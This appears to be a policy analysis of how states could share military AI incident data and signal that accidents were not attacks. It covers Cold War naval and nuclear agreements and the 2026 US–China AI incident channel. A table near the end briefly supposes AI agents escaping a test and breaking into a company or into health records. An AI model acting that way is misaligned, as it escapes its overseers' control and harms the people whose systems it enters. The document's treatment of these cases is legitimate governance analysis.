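An incident report can contain anything from a suggested test to the steps that trigger a fault, so the risk of revealing secrets depends on what states include. Rivals could reasonably begin with procedures and warnings. One Cold War precedent is the permissive action link, a device that prevents unauthorised nuclear detonation. The United States shared basic designs for these devices with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the simplicity of the early devices, which American officials could explain without compromising weapons secrets.

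Another advantage of warnings between rivals is that the recipient can check them by testing its own software. A false warning would waste some engineers' time but do little damage unless somebody changed a system without testing it first. The harder problem is that each side may send trivial cases and keep the useful ones. The two governments could agree beforehand on the number and type of records and exchange them simultaneously, but neither could be sure that the other had sent its most useful cases.

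A **trusted third party** can hide who wrote a record, which is impossible when two states exchange records directly. The best evidence for using one comes from nuclear intelligence. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) found that states shared more intelligence after the International Atomic Energy Agency became better able to protect it, and that the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to other international organisations. It argues that states withhold evidence of rule-breaking when disclosure could reveal their intelligence sources or commercial secrets.

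The parallel is imperfect because those states were informing on somebody else, which can be attractive in itself, whereas an incident record admits a failure of one's own. Carnegie and Carson also note that confidentiality gives the states that supply information some quiet influence and is in tension with an international body's commitment to openness. A third party for military AI would also have difficulty finding staff who understand the systems and whom every member trusts. Members could limit the damage from a leak by sanitising records before sending them, so that the third party learns which state wrote a record but not the software version.

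The third party could also notice patterns across reports. If three navies each report one odd failure with wooden hulls, only someone who sees all three reports will suspect a common cause, perhaps a shared set of training images. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that every civilian reporting duty it examined requires a company or public body to report on its own activities, and that none requires anyone to combine reports from different providers.

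**Public release** reaches states that have no other channel for receiving incident data, as well as suppliers and researchers who might find a fix. It suits procedures and general warnings, which do little harm if an enemy reads them. It would also add to the public record, which now depends on journalists. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), for example, analyses press coverage. A government cannot take back a record once it is published, so a cautious government would send it through a closed channel first.

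### What secure computation can and cannot do

Secure computation methods use cryptography to let several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Suppose three navies want to know how many times in total their ship classifiers have mistaken civilian boats for warships. The counts are 4, 1 and 7, and each navy finds its own count embarrassing.

Each navy splits its count into three random numbers that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others. The first might split 4 into 10, −9 and 3. The second splits 1 into −2, 6 and −3, and the third splits 7 into 5, 8 and −6. Each then adds up the three pieces it holds and announces the result. The first navy announces 10 − 2 + 5 = 13, the second −9 + 6 + 8 = 5, and the third 3 − 3 − 6 = −6. The announcements sum to 12, the correct total, and no navy has seen another's count. (Real systems use very large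 random numbers and a form of clock arithmetic, so that the pieces give nothing away.)

With a few additions, navies could calculate a joint failure rate if they also entered the number of vessels classified. Related methods let two states find out which failures they have in common without revealing the others. They can also let one state run secret test images through another's secret model, although this can be very slow. These calculations could partly replace the third party for members that do not trust one.

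Even when the calculation reveals only the total, participants can sometimes work out each other's counts. If only two rivals take part, each can subtract its own count from the total to get the other's. In a group of three, two members can pool their counts to calculate the third's.

Secure computation also cannot check whether states enter accurate numbers. If the third navy enters 2 instead of 7, the total comes out as 7 instead of 12, and nothing in the computation reveals the error. The navy may not be lying, because its crews may never have reported the other five cases. A state can partly address this problem by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of each log soon after the log is made. An inspector who later sees the log can use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has altered it since. But the log may have been inaccurate from the start, and the state may not have published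 fingerprints for all its logs. Checking for either problem requires outside evidence, such as inspections or radar tracks held by others.

### Why would a state report at all?

Suppose that in a group of *n* states, each report gives every other member a benefit *b* and the reporting state a loss *c*, which includes staff time, embarrassment and the chance that somebody exploits the information. If every state files one report, each gains (*n* − 1)*b* and loses *c*, so membership is worthwhile when (*n* − 1)*b* is greater than *c*. With six states, a benefit of 2 and a loss of 7, each state gains 10 and loses 7, for a net gain of 3.

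A member that withholds its report while the others share theirs still receives 10 and gives up nothing. Its report would help only the others, so in any single round it does better by withholding, whatever they do. If all six members reason this way, no one reports and they all receive zero.

The group can change this by cutting off members that do not contribute. If it permanently expels a state after one missed report, withholding brings 10 once and nothing afterwards, while reporting brings 3 in every round. Reporting is then the better choice if the state values each round at least *c*/((*n* − 1)*b*) as much as the one before, which is 70% with these numbers. A government that expects to leave office soon, or to go to war, may not be that patient.

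A third party can make sharing worthwhile even for impatient states by holding all the reports until every member has deposited one. A state that withholds its report then receives nothing in that round, so its payoff is zero, compared with 3 if it shares.

Removing sensitive details from records also helps. If this reduces the benefit of each report from 2 to 1.5 and the harm to its author from 7 to 3, each member comes out 4.5 ahead instead of 3, and the required patience falls from 70% to 40%. A less informative record can therefore support a better exchange, provided the removed details were more dangerous to the author than useful to the readers.

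By the same arithmetic, groups might stay small. A seventh member raises each existing member's benefit from 10 to 12. But if the new member is a rival whose presence raises what each member loses by reporting from 7 to 10, the original six each have a net gain of 2 instead of 3 and good reason to keep it out.

The model leaves out several practical considerations. Incidents do not happen on a schedule, so a rule that expelled members with nothing to report would punish the safest states or encourage them to invent incidents. The group could instead accept near misses, exercise results or a signed statement that there was nothing to report, though a dishonest member could sign such a statement falsely. A state that shares a report may also benefit when foreign systems near its own ships become safer. RAND makes this argument for helping China with safety, citing permissive action links.

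### The 2023 workshop and what followed

In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on confidence-building measures for foundation models, which are large AI models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Participants came from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Shoker and colleagues recorded a proposal for sharing incidents, as well as proposals for hotlines and joint exercises.

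The participants suggested a database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, modelled on public collections such as the AI Incident Database. It might focus on unusual vulnerabilities and behaviour that developers had not expected. The participants did not settle what would count as an incident, why anyone would take part, or how to ensure accurate reports while protecting privacy and intellectual property. They looked for possible answers in other industries, which use anonymisation, encryption, trusted third parties, access controls and security audits. They thought sharing could be as simple as an informal meeting between companies, but might eventually need an international body similar to the emergency response teams in cyber security.

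Companies have since done something like the simpler version. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names the companies in the pilot as Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It lists nine permitted uses for the information, all related to safety or security.

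The companies have exchanged information about security flaws, collections of "jailbreaks" (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum credits the exchange with concrete improvements in members' safety and security. It doesn't say how many reports were shared or give an example of a harm prevented, so its account is good evidence that competitors will share but weaker evidence of how much they gain.

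Parts of the agreement would also work between states. The Forum recommends keeping voluntary exchanges separate from compulsory reporting, so that companies do not withhold information for fear of triggering a legal duty. A military exchange could adopt the same separation and an equally narrow scope. The list of permitted uses would work less well. A company that breaks the agreement risks being expelled from the group and possibly sued, but a rival navy could study a record for military purposes without anyone finding out.

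Other civilian arrangements are still patchy. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, even with military AI excluded. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) ranks information and incident sharing as the second most important item on its agenda, and observes that organisations share their lessons inconsistently, if at all. Incident sharing between armed forces is less advanced. Argüello was still recommending basic steps, such as points of contact and voluntary reporting of serious incidents, at UN exchanges in Geneva in June 2026.

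The founder of the AI Incident Database thinks part of the obstacle lies within companies, and wants their legal and engineering departments to work together more closely. Armed forces have a similar division between the engineers who understand a fault and the lawyers and security officers who decide what can be shared. If they agree on a template before an incident, with a default rule for handling each field, they won't have to argue over every line during an investigation.

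### Could a rival exploit a disclosed weakness?

Sharing incident data could sometimes help an enemy exploit a fault, and a government would then be right to withhold the finding. The danger is greatest when the record identifies a particular system, the fault is still present, and an enemy can create the conditions that trigger it. An enemy that already knows about the fault, or could easily find it, gains much less from the disclosure.

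How much a state can safely share also depends on the kind of error. The patrol vessel in the example raised a false alarm. An enemy could exploit this by sending fishing boats towards it in the hope that it fires on civilians, but that would require willing or deceived crews and a careless operator. If the vessel had instead classed an attack craft as a fishing boat, an enemy could use the same level of detail to approach unnoticed. States can therefore be more open about false alarms, which are also the errors most likely to kill civilians or start a crisis. They should be more careful about disclosing how they fixed them. Developers often reduce false alarms by making a system slower to raise an alert, and an enemy who knows the new setting may be able to avoid detection.

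The objection weakens over time, though less reliably than with ordinary software. A conventional program is usually safe from a known flaw once every user has installed the fix. But retraining a neural network may only make an error rarer, and models trained on similar images can share the same weakness. A navy should therefore test the retrained model against the original failure, and against deliberate attempts to reproduce it, before it treats the finding as safe to release.

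Secrecy also carries risks. If the navy tells nobody about the problem with wooden hulls in low sun, its allies may go on operating vessels with the same flaw, and so may the rival whose patrols encounter fishermen from the navy's own country. The navy can usually share the suggested test at once, hold the causal finding until its fleet has the new software, and give the steps to reproduce the error only to allies that run the same system. If it cannot fix a fault, even the suggested test may reveal too much. It can still keep its vessels away from fishing grounds at dusk without explaining why.

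## How can a state show that an AI incident was not an attack?

A state can rarely prove within a few hours that an incident was an accident, because it holds most of the evidence about its own intentions. It can make the claim easier to believe by telling the other side beforehand how its systems behave, and by quickly taking steps that an attacker would be reluctant to take, such as grounding the rest of the fleet. The United States and the Soviet Union worked out procedures for such messages between 1971 and 1989, and the main proposal for autonomous systems is partly based on them.

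### Four agreements between Washington and Moscow

The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which deals with nuclear accidents, names "technical malfunction or human failure" among the events that could trigger a nuclear war. According to Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War*, each side must notify the other immediately if its early-warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if an unexplained incident might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. The duty to notify therefore applies to a state that observes an incident as well as to the one that owns the weapon, which would suit a state whose warning software indicates an attack that makes no sense. The weapon's owner must also try to make it harmless or destroy it.

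The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement covers more ordinary encounters. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber made several low passes near an American aircraft carrier, then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing everyone aboard. The agreement requires ships to stay well clear of each other and bans mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side. Crews may not shine searchlights into a ship's bridge or perform aerobatics over the ship. The Federation of American Scientists notes that each side must normally give three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

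The agreement doesn't set minimum distances. Moscow wanted them, but the US Navy insisted on general rules of conduct. A Russian admiral was still complaining about the omission in 2016, according to an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The article suggests that fixed distances may now make sense, since radar and satellite navigation can measure them easily. A rule to stay 500 metres away would also be much easier to program into a drone than an instruction to use "caution and prudence".

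The U.S. Navy's *United States/Russian Federation Incidents at Sea and Dangerous Military Activities Agreements* (2008) also lists short signals that crews can use to explain their actions. "UY3" followed by a number announces gunnery practice and the direction of the danger. "PJ3" means "Caution, I have a steering casualty", so a crew can explain a loss of control before the other crew has to guess the cause. The receiving crew replies "ZL1" if it understands and "ZL3" if it does not. An uncrewed vessel could send PJ3 automatically when it detected a fault in its own steering, but it could not warn of a software error that it had failed to detect.

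After an incident, American commanders must report promptly, without waiting for full documentation, so that naval headquarters can raise the matter with the Russian naval attaché. These conversations are not diplomatic protests. A detailed report follows within 15 working days, with a chronology, a chart and, ideally, video, which the instruction describes as "by far the most convincing evidence of a violation". Under the instruction, the details of an incident do not normally need to be secret.

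Delegations from the two navies then discuss the year's cases at an annual review. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022) describes how the 1980 review was nearly postponed. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days around one ship, the USS Harlan County. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the proper place to complain about violations, and the American delegation went to Moscow but declined the lavish parties. In 1983 John Lehman, the US Navy secretary, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at these meetings, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers.

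The *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) gave Washington and Moscow each an office for exchanging notifications, including notices of missile launches. Russia kept sending launch notices through these centres after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, according to *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024). *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) found that modest bilateral agreements on launch notices had proved "durable and successful", even though no arms control agreement now limits the American and Russian nuclear arsenals.

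The 1989 agreement on dangerous military activities comes closest to covering a stray drone. It applies to unintentional entry into the other side's territory, hazardous use of lasers, dangerous interference with command networks, and hampering operations in areas that both sides have marked for special caution. But its procedures depend on the intruder having a crew who can answer the radio, so an operator would have to respond on behalf of a drone that has lost its link. The agreement binds only American and Russian forces, though European states have a broader rule on hazardous military incidents in the Vienna Document.

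### Did the 1972 agreement reduce incidents?

*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo took the number from an article by a retired admiral, so its origin is unclear, but he was arguing against a similar deal with China and had no reason to exaggerate the drop. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s.

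The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement alone. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) shows that incidents fell markedly from late 1968 through 1969, before negotiations had begun, and rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels. A comparison that starts in a year with many incidents will exaggerate the agreement's effect. The agreement and the calmer behaviour may also have had the same causes. Both navies feared escalation, both had spy ships that the other could harass, and relations were improving. A Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that his admirals worried about how their young captains handled their ships.

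Better relations can't fully explain the restraint, because it continued after relations worsened. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Winkler's doctoral thesis, *Cold War at sea*, found that behaviour stayed professional, with small exceptions, through the hostile early 1980s, and that the navy-to-navy channel changed conduct more than ordinary diplomacy had. That comparison is probably the best evidence for the agreement, since it covers two ways of handling the same rivals. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) calls that year's Russian fly-bys "rare hiccups".

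Yuan Zhang of Wuhan University is more sceptical, arguing in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation". The Black Sea collisions of February 1988 partly support him. Two Soviet warships deliberately rammed two American warships that were testing Soviet claims to territorial waters. Redden and Saunders likewise attribute China's later harassment of American ships to its motives rather than a lack of rules. An incidents agreement does little to restrain a government that finds the risk of a collision useful, though it helps states that want to avoid one.

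*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) attributes the success of the Incidents at Sea (INCSEA) agreement partly to its simple text, its naval drafters and the lack of publicity. An agreement on autonomous systems could copy all of these. Chai also mentions a common professional culture and the ease of verifying what happened, which would be harder to reproduce because a naval officer can judge another ship's turn by watching it but can't judge another country's software that way.

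### The proposed International Autonomous Incidents Agreement

In their 2021 paper for CNAS, Horowitz and Scharre suggested an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. They offered it as an idea for study and did not draft a treaty text. It would not have to be legally binding, but states would need to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

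An agreement would mainly set rules for behaviour that outsiders can observe, such as how autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles move near other countries' forces. Horowitz and Scharre want the rules to be self-enforcing, so that a state that breaks them harms itself. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works this way, because enemy soldiers who expect to be killed if they surrender will fight to the end.

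One option is a "shoot-second" rule, under which an autonomous system never fires unless it is fired at. A state could announce the rule on its own, and if every state did the same, no machine would fire the first shot as long as each one correctly detected when it was under fire. Such detection can fail. The Patriot battery that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 was tracking a missile that did not exist. A ship with similar software could open fire in response to a false detection, and the other side's ship would then be following the rule when it returned fire.

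States may also abandon a rule that puts them at too great a military disadvantage. The old law on capturing merchant ships required a submarine to surface before it attacked, which exposed it to gunfire, and compliance broke down in the First World War. States could likewise abandon a shoot-second rule if the first salvo between two drone swarms usually decided the fight.

The paper also suggests marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts that show how autonomous they are. A neighbour who knew that nobody was steering a vessel might interpret an odd turn more charitably. But a state could put the same mark on a crewed or remotely controlled vessel to excuse a deliberate provocation. Many systems also switch between modes, and even operators have misunderstood what their own automated systems were doing. A foreign captain would know much less.

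States could also prevent some incidents by keeping autonomous systems out of certain areas, such as demilitarised zones, airline routes and disputed waters. But governments are least willing to accept such a rule in the places that need it, since withdrawing forces can look like giving up a claim. Horowitz and Scharre expect such a rule to work best where both sides already accept that an area is in dispute and have some military arrangements there.

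The last element is communication. States would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces would consult each other about any questions, possibly over a hotline. Communication needs the least new technology of all the elements, and it would still be useful if the rest of the agreement failed.

CNAS developed the idea further at a 2023 workshop, described in Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, had given $100,000 for the project. The draft paper discussed at the workshop covered all uncrewed systems, because an observer cannot tell a remotely piloted drone from an autonomous one when the only difference is software. This sensible change makes marking levels of autonomy less important. The draft also found that a 2014 memorandum between the United States and China seems to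 exclude uncrewed vessels from its definition of military vessels.

Participants discussed, but did not settle, whether an uncrewed vessel that follows the ordinary collision regulations is behaving responsibly enough and how states might share the results of accident investigations. One participant thought people had spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems than in all the years before.

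### When does notification pay?

Suppose a state's drone has fired across a border by mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the neighbour takes this for an attack if it hears nothing, and *q* the chance if it receives a notice. Let *L* be the loss from retaliation, and *R* the harm from disclosure, such as embarrassment or a clue about a weakness. The state's expected loss is *pL* if it stays silent and *qL* + *R* if it notifies the neighbour, so notifying is better when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *R*.

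With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.1, *L* = 100 and *R* = 5, the notice reduces the expected loss from retaliation by 20, which is more than *R*, so the state should send it. If the worst likely response were a stiff protest and *L* were 10, the reduction would be 2, which is less than *R*. Governments may therefore keep quiet about small incidents and have little practice in sending notices when a serious one happens. A standard form that reveals almost nothing would help by lowering *R*.

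The calculation also changes if the neighbour has not detected the incident. In that case *p* might be 0.02, and a notice that raised it to 0.1 would make retaliation more likely. This favours silence, unless the neighbour is likely to find out later.

The larger problem is that an attacker can send the same message. Suppose the neighbour believes that 30 in 100 incidents like this are attacks, and the chance that it reads an incident as hostile equals the probability that the incident is an attack. If honest states always send a notice, this chance, *q*, depends on how often attackers also claim an accident.

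| Share of attackers who also claim an accident | *q* | Net gain from an honest notice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 25 |
| 26% | 0.10 | 15 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 7 |
| 78% | 0.25 | 0 |
| All | 0.30 | −5 |

If every attacker claims an accident, *q* equals *p*, so the neighbour learns nothing from the message and the honest state has lost 5 for no benefit.

The table holds *p* fixed at 0.3, which is realistic only while many honest states stay silent. Once they routinely send notices, silence looks like guilt and *p* rises. A government might then have to send a message that hardly anyone believes, because saying nothing would be worse.

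### What makes the claim believable?

An honest state needs to add something to its message that an attacker would not copy. With the numbers above, a notice that removed all suspicion would prevent a loss of 30 and cause a loss of 5, so the state could accept a further loss of up to 25 to be believed. Suppose it loses 8 by grounding its drones for a week. An attacker who needs the same drones for a second wave might lose 60 by grounding them, and won't do it if the deception is worth only 40 to him. But an attacker who planned a single strike would also lose only 8, so the neighbour learns little from the grounding.

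**Halting similar systems** is one of the few measures that can work within hours, and the neighbouring state can partly check it on radar. It also improves safety, since every drone with the same software may have the same fault. In wartime, halting them could be too dangerous because it would expose the owner to its other enemies.

Shoker and colleagues argue that **prior notice** of a weakness in an AI model will make a state more credible when it later blames an incident on that weakness. This is plausible, but a state planning an attack could disclose a weakness to prepare an alibi, and an enemy could exploit any weakness that is disclosed. Notice of a particular flight or test is safer, provided it reaches the right people. Norway told Russia in advance about the launch of a scientific rocket in January 1995, but the message did not reach the radar crews. They reported a possible missile,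 and the alert went up to President Yeltsin.

A warning during the incident may not be enough either. In September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned the Polish armed forces that drones were approaching and said that jamming had sent them off course. The Polish government still called the incursion deliberate, and its foreign minister argued that a malfunction might explain one or two drones but not 19. This argument is weaker for AI systems, because a fault in shared software can send a whole group off course at once.

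Preserved logs can show what the system detected, what it recommended and whether anybody gave an order. They are most persuasive if the state published a cryptographic fingerprint of them before it knew there would be a dispute. Even genuine logs may not settle whether the incident was an attack. *Mending the “Broken Arrow”* (Kahn, 2022) points out that it can be hard to tell whether an act was planned when the state that uses the system understands it poorly. An attacker could also set up the software to make a mistake that serves its purpose, and an accurate log would then make the attack look like an accident.

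Joint inspection therefore matters more than the logs alone, because foreign experts can question the operators and try to reproduce the fault. In 1904, Russian warships in the North Sea fired on British fishing boats that they had mistaken for Japanese torpedo boats. Chai lists the case among incidents that could have caused a major war. Admirals from five countries examined the evidence in Paris, and Russia paid compensation.

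In 2022, an Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed without killing anyone. Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to acknowledge the launch publicly, blamed a technical malfunction and refused a joint inquiry. Five months later, it changed its explanation and dismissed three officers for failing to follow procedure. If India had initially said only that nobody had ordered the launch, its statement would have been more consistent with its later findings.

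**Compensation** comes too late to prevent immediate retaliation, and a rich attacker could afford it. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The United States apologised, blamed errors in its targeting databases, and paid $4.5 million to the victims and $28 million for the building, but China did not accept the explanation. A government that blamed an AI targeting tool today would face the same difficulty, because blaming a technical error sounds like an excuse even when the error is real.

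### Experiments on escalation with uncrewed systems

In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reports on wargames in which national security professionals faced similar crises. The other side shot down a drone in some games and an aircraft with people aboard in others, and the players responded with more restraint when they had lost a drone. Real events fit this finding. President Trump called off strikes on Iran in June 2019 after it shot down an American drone, saying the strikes would have killed too many people in return for an unmanned aircraft. When a Russian fighter collided with an American drone over the Black Sea in March 2023, the United States released the video and did not retaliate.

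This result is encouraging, but it concerns a state that has lost its own drone. It doesn't show how a state reacts when somebody else's drone crosses its border or kills its soldiers. The drones in the games also had remote pilots, so players had less reason to wonder whether a human had intended the act.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a wargame with more autonomous forces, set in a crisis in East Asia. The speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen.

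The exercise at the CNAS workshop came closer to testing incident agreements. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution set it in 2030, with large numbers of American and Chinese autonomous systems around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Groups considered how the crisis might unfold depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had already adopted. Founders Pledge says the exercise revealed several areas for improvement but doesn't report how the groups' decisions differed, so readers can't tell from its account which measures worked.

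Researchers have also begun to use AI models as players in wargames. *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth, Schneider and others, compared the responses of 214 national security experts and language models to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The responses were broadly similar, but the models differed significantly from the experts in the particular actions they chose. Newer models may do better, but simulated players are a doubtful guide to whether a frightened general would believe an apology.

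None of these studies measured *p* and *q*. An experiment could measure them by presenting officials from several countries with the same scenario, an intrusion by an armed autonomous drone, and varying whether and how quickly a notice arrives. Some notices would contain only a denial, and others would also announce that the owner had grounded its fleet or invited inspectors. The experiment should also include cases in which the sender is lying, since officials who know that every notice is honest will trust it more than a real government would.

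## What have the United States and China agreed about AI incidents?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI. Each government published a single sentence about the channel. American officials have since described it as a way for the two sides to warn each other about serious incidents with advanced AI models, so it may not cover a military drone that strays across a border or opens fire by mistake. The two armed forces plan a separate memorandum on crisis communication, which might cover such incidents.

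### From Geneva to New York

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes that meeting as "setting up the table", with no major agreement. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

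The nuclear statement is a political commitment with no means of verification. It concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, which a president could make personally in response to a false alarm from warning software. It therefore rules out one very dangerous use of AI but does little about incidents that start with a misreading.

Official talks on AI then lapsed. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without them. When President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump's science adviser later met China's science minister at a G20 gathering in North Carolina. Domino Theory's *Where the U.S. and China Stand on AI Safety*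 reports that both countries signed a set of principles on emerging technologies there.

The idea of an incident channel became public on 20 September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how it would work, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) shows that the officials discussed AI during trade consultations, and that setting may affect who runs the channel.

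### The September texts

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the Chinese account, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (Li and Yan, 2026), Xi proposed that the two countries continue discussing AI's risks and benefits, work together to prevent its misuse and keep the technology under human control. Trump agreed that they should keep talking.

In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has the same sentence with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts also announce a dialogue, whose next exchange would take place "by November 2026" in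 the American version and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

"SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. The difference should not change what the channel covers, but it could confuse a duty officer handling a faulty target-recognition program, because "superintelligence" usually means AI far more capable than any human. A shared definition in both languages would prevent this confusion.

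After the eight numbered results, the Chinese text provides for a military memorandum of understanding, which the two armed forces are to conclude on "crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible". *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, called the Chinese statement light on details and found no major breakthroughs in the summit. It also quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who thought the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability last longer.

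The memorandum would follow similar agreements between the two defence ministries, which agreed in 2008 on a telephone link and in 2015 on a procedure for using it in a crisis. The Chinese list includes no explanation of what the new document would add. The two countries' 2014 memorandum seems to leave out uncrewed vessels, so naming uncrewed systems explicitly would be an obvious improvement.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

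The public evidence does not settle what the United States and China have agreed about AI incidents, though expectations were fairly high. In October The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported that officials were discussing AI cooperation as a possible result of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen. On 10 November Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

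Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account by Yang and Wang (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, Xi called for closer communication to guard against AI risks, and Trump listed superintelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for cooperation. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention the incident channel or a session of the dialogue. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as planned for November.

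Officials may have met without announcing it. But China's commerce ministry did publicise a comparable meeting, announcing on 19 November that the new Board of Trade had met by video six days earlier, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The lack of a similar announcement about AI is therefore mild evidence that the session was delayed or produced little. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

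Accounts conflict on whether the channel is operating. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, said he understood that it was already running. His remark appeared in early October in a Chinese state television programme, CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026). Five weeks later, Bessent mentioned only an agreement to establish the channel, and EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reported it as a plan. Bessent's account deserves more weight because he took part in the talks, while Rudd was repeating what he had heard. Both could be right if officials already have an informal arrangement.

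### What the texts leave open

Neither government has published a threshold for sending an alert. In September Bessent mentioned incidents that could threaten national security. By November he was describing warnings about serious incidents involving either side's models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The two descriptions cover different events.

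| Event | Could it threaten national security? | Is it a serious incident involving an advanced model? |
|---|---|---|
| American AI agents escape a test and break into a Chinese company | Arguably | Yes |
| A chatbot used by naval intelligence misreports a Chinese ship's cargo | Yes, if sailors prepare to board | Perhaps |
| An armed drone crosses a border after its navigation software fails | Yes | Probably not, because such software is usually small and specialised |
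| An AI agent breaks into a third country's health records | Probably not | Yes, but neither country is the victim |

The second row resembles a reported near miss. CCTV News relayed a CNN story from September about an American patrol that had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report wrongly linked its cargo to nuclear material. An officer checked again and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Chinese state television had an obvious reason to publicise the story, and its account omits the ship's nationality and the date. If the account is accurate, a decision-support system nearly caused a confrontation at sea. It is unclear whether either description of the channel would have required anyone to report the incident.

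The governments also haven't announced **who will staff the channel**. Bessent's role suggests the Treasury on the American side, and He Lifeng is responsible for economic policy on the Chinese side. Those offices could handle an AI incident that disrupted banks, but they would be poorly placed to respond to a drone that had just fired on a patrol boat, since a Treasury official can't order a fleet to hold its fire and would have to find someone who can. The link to trade is also a risk, because the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 and the two governments are still arguing about AI chips.

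Neither government has published a deadline for replying to an alert, and EconoTimes notes that official statements do not explain what happens after one. The published sentences include no designated points of contact, classification of incidents or emergency procedures. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would help clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis if it had these features.

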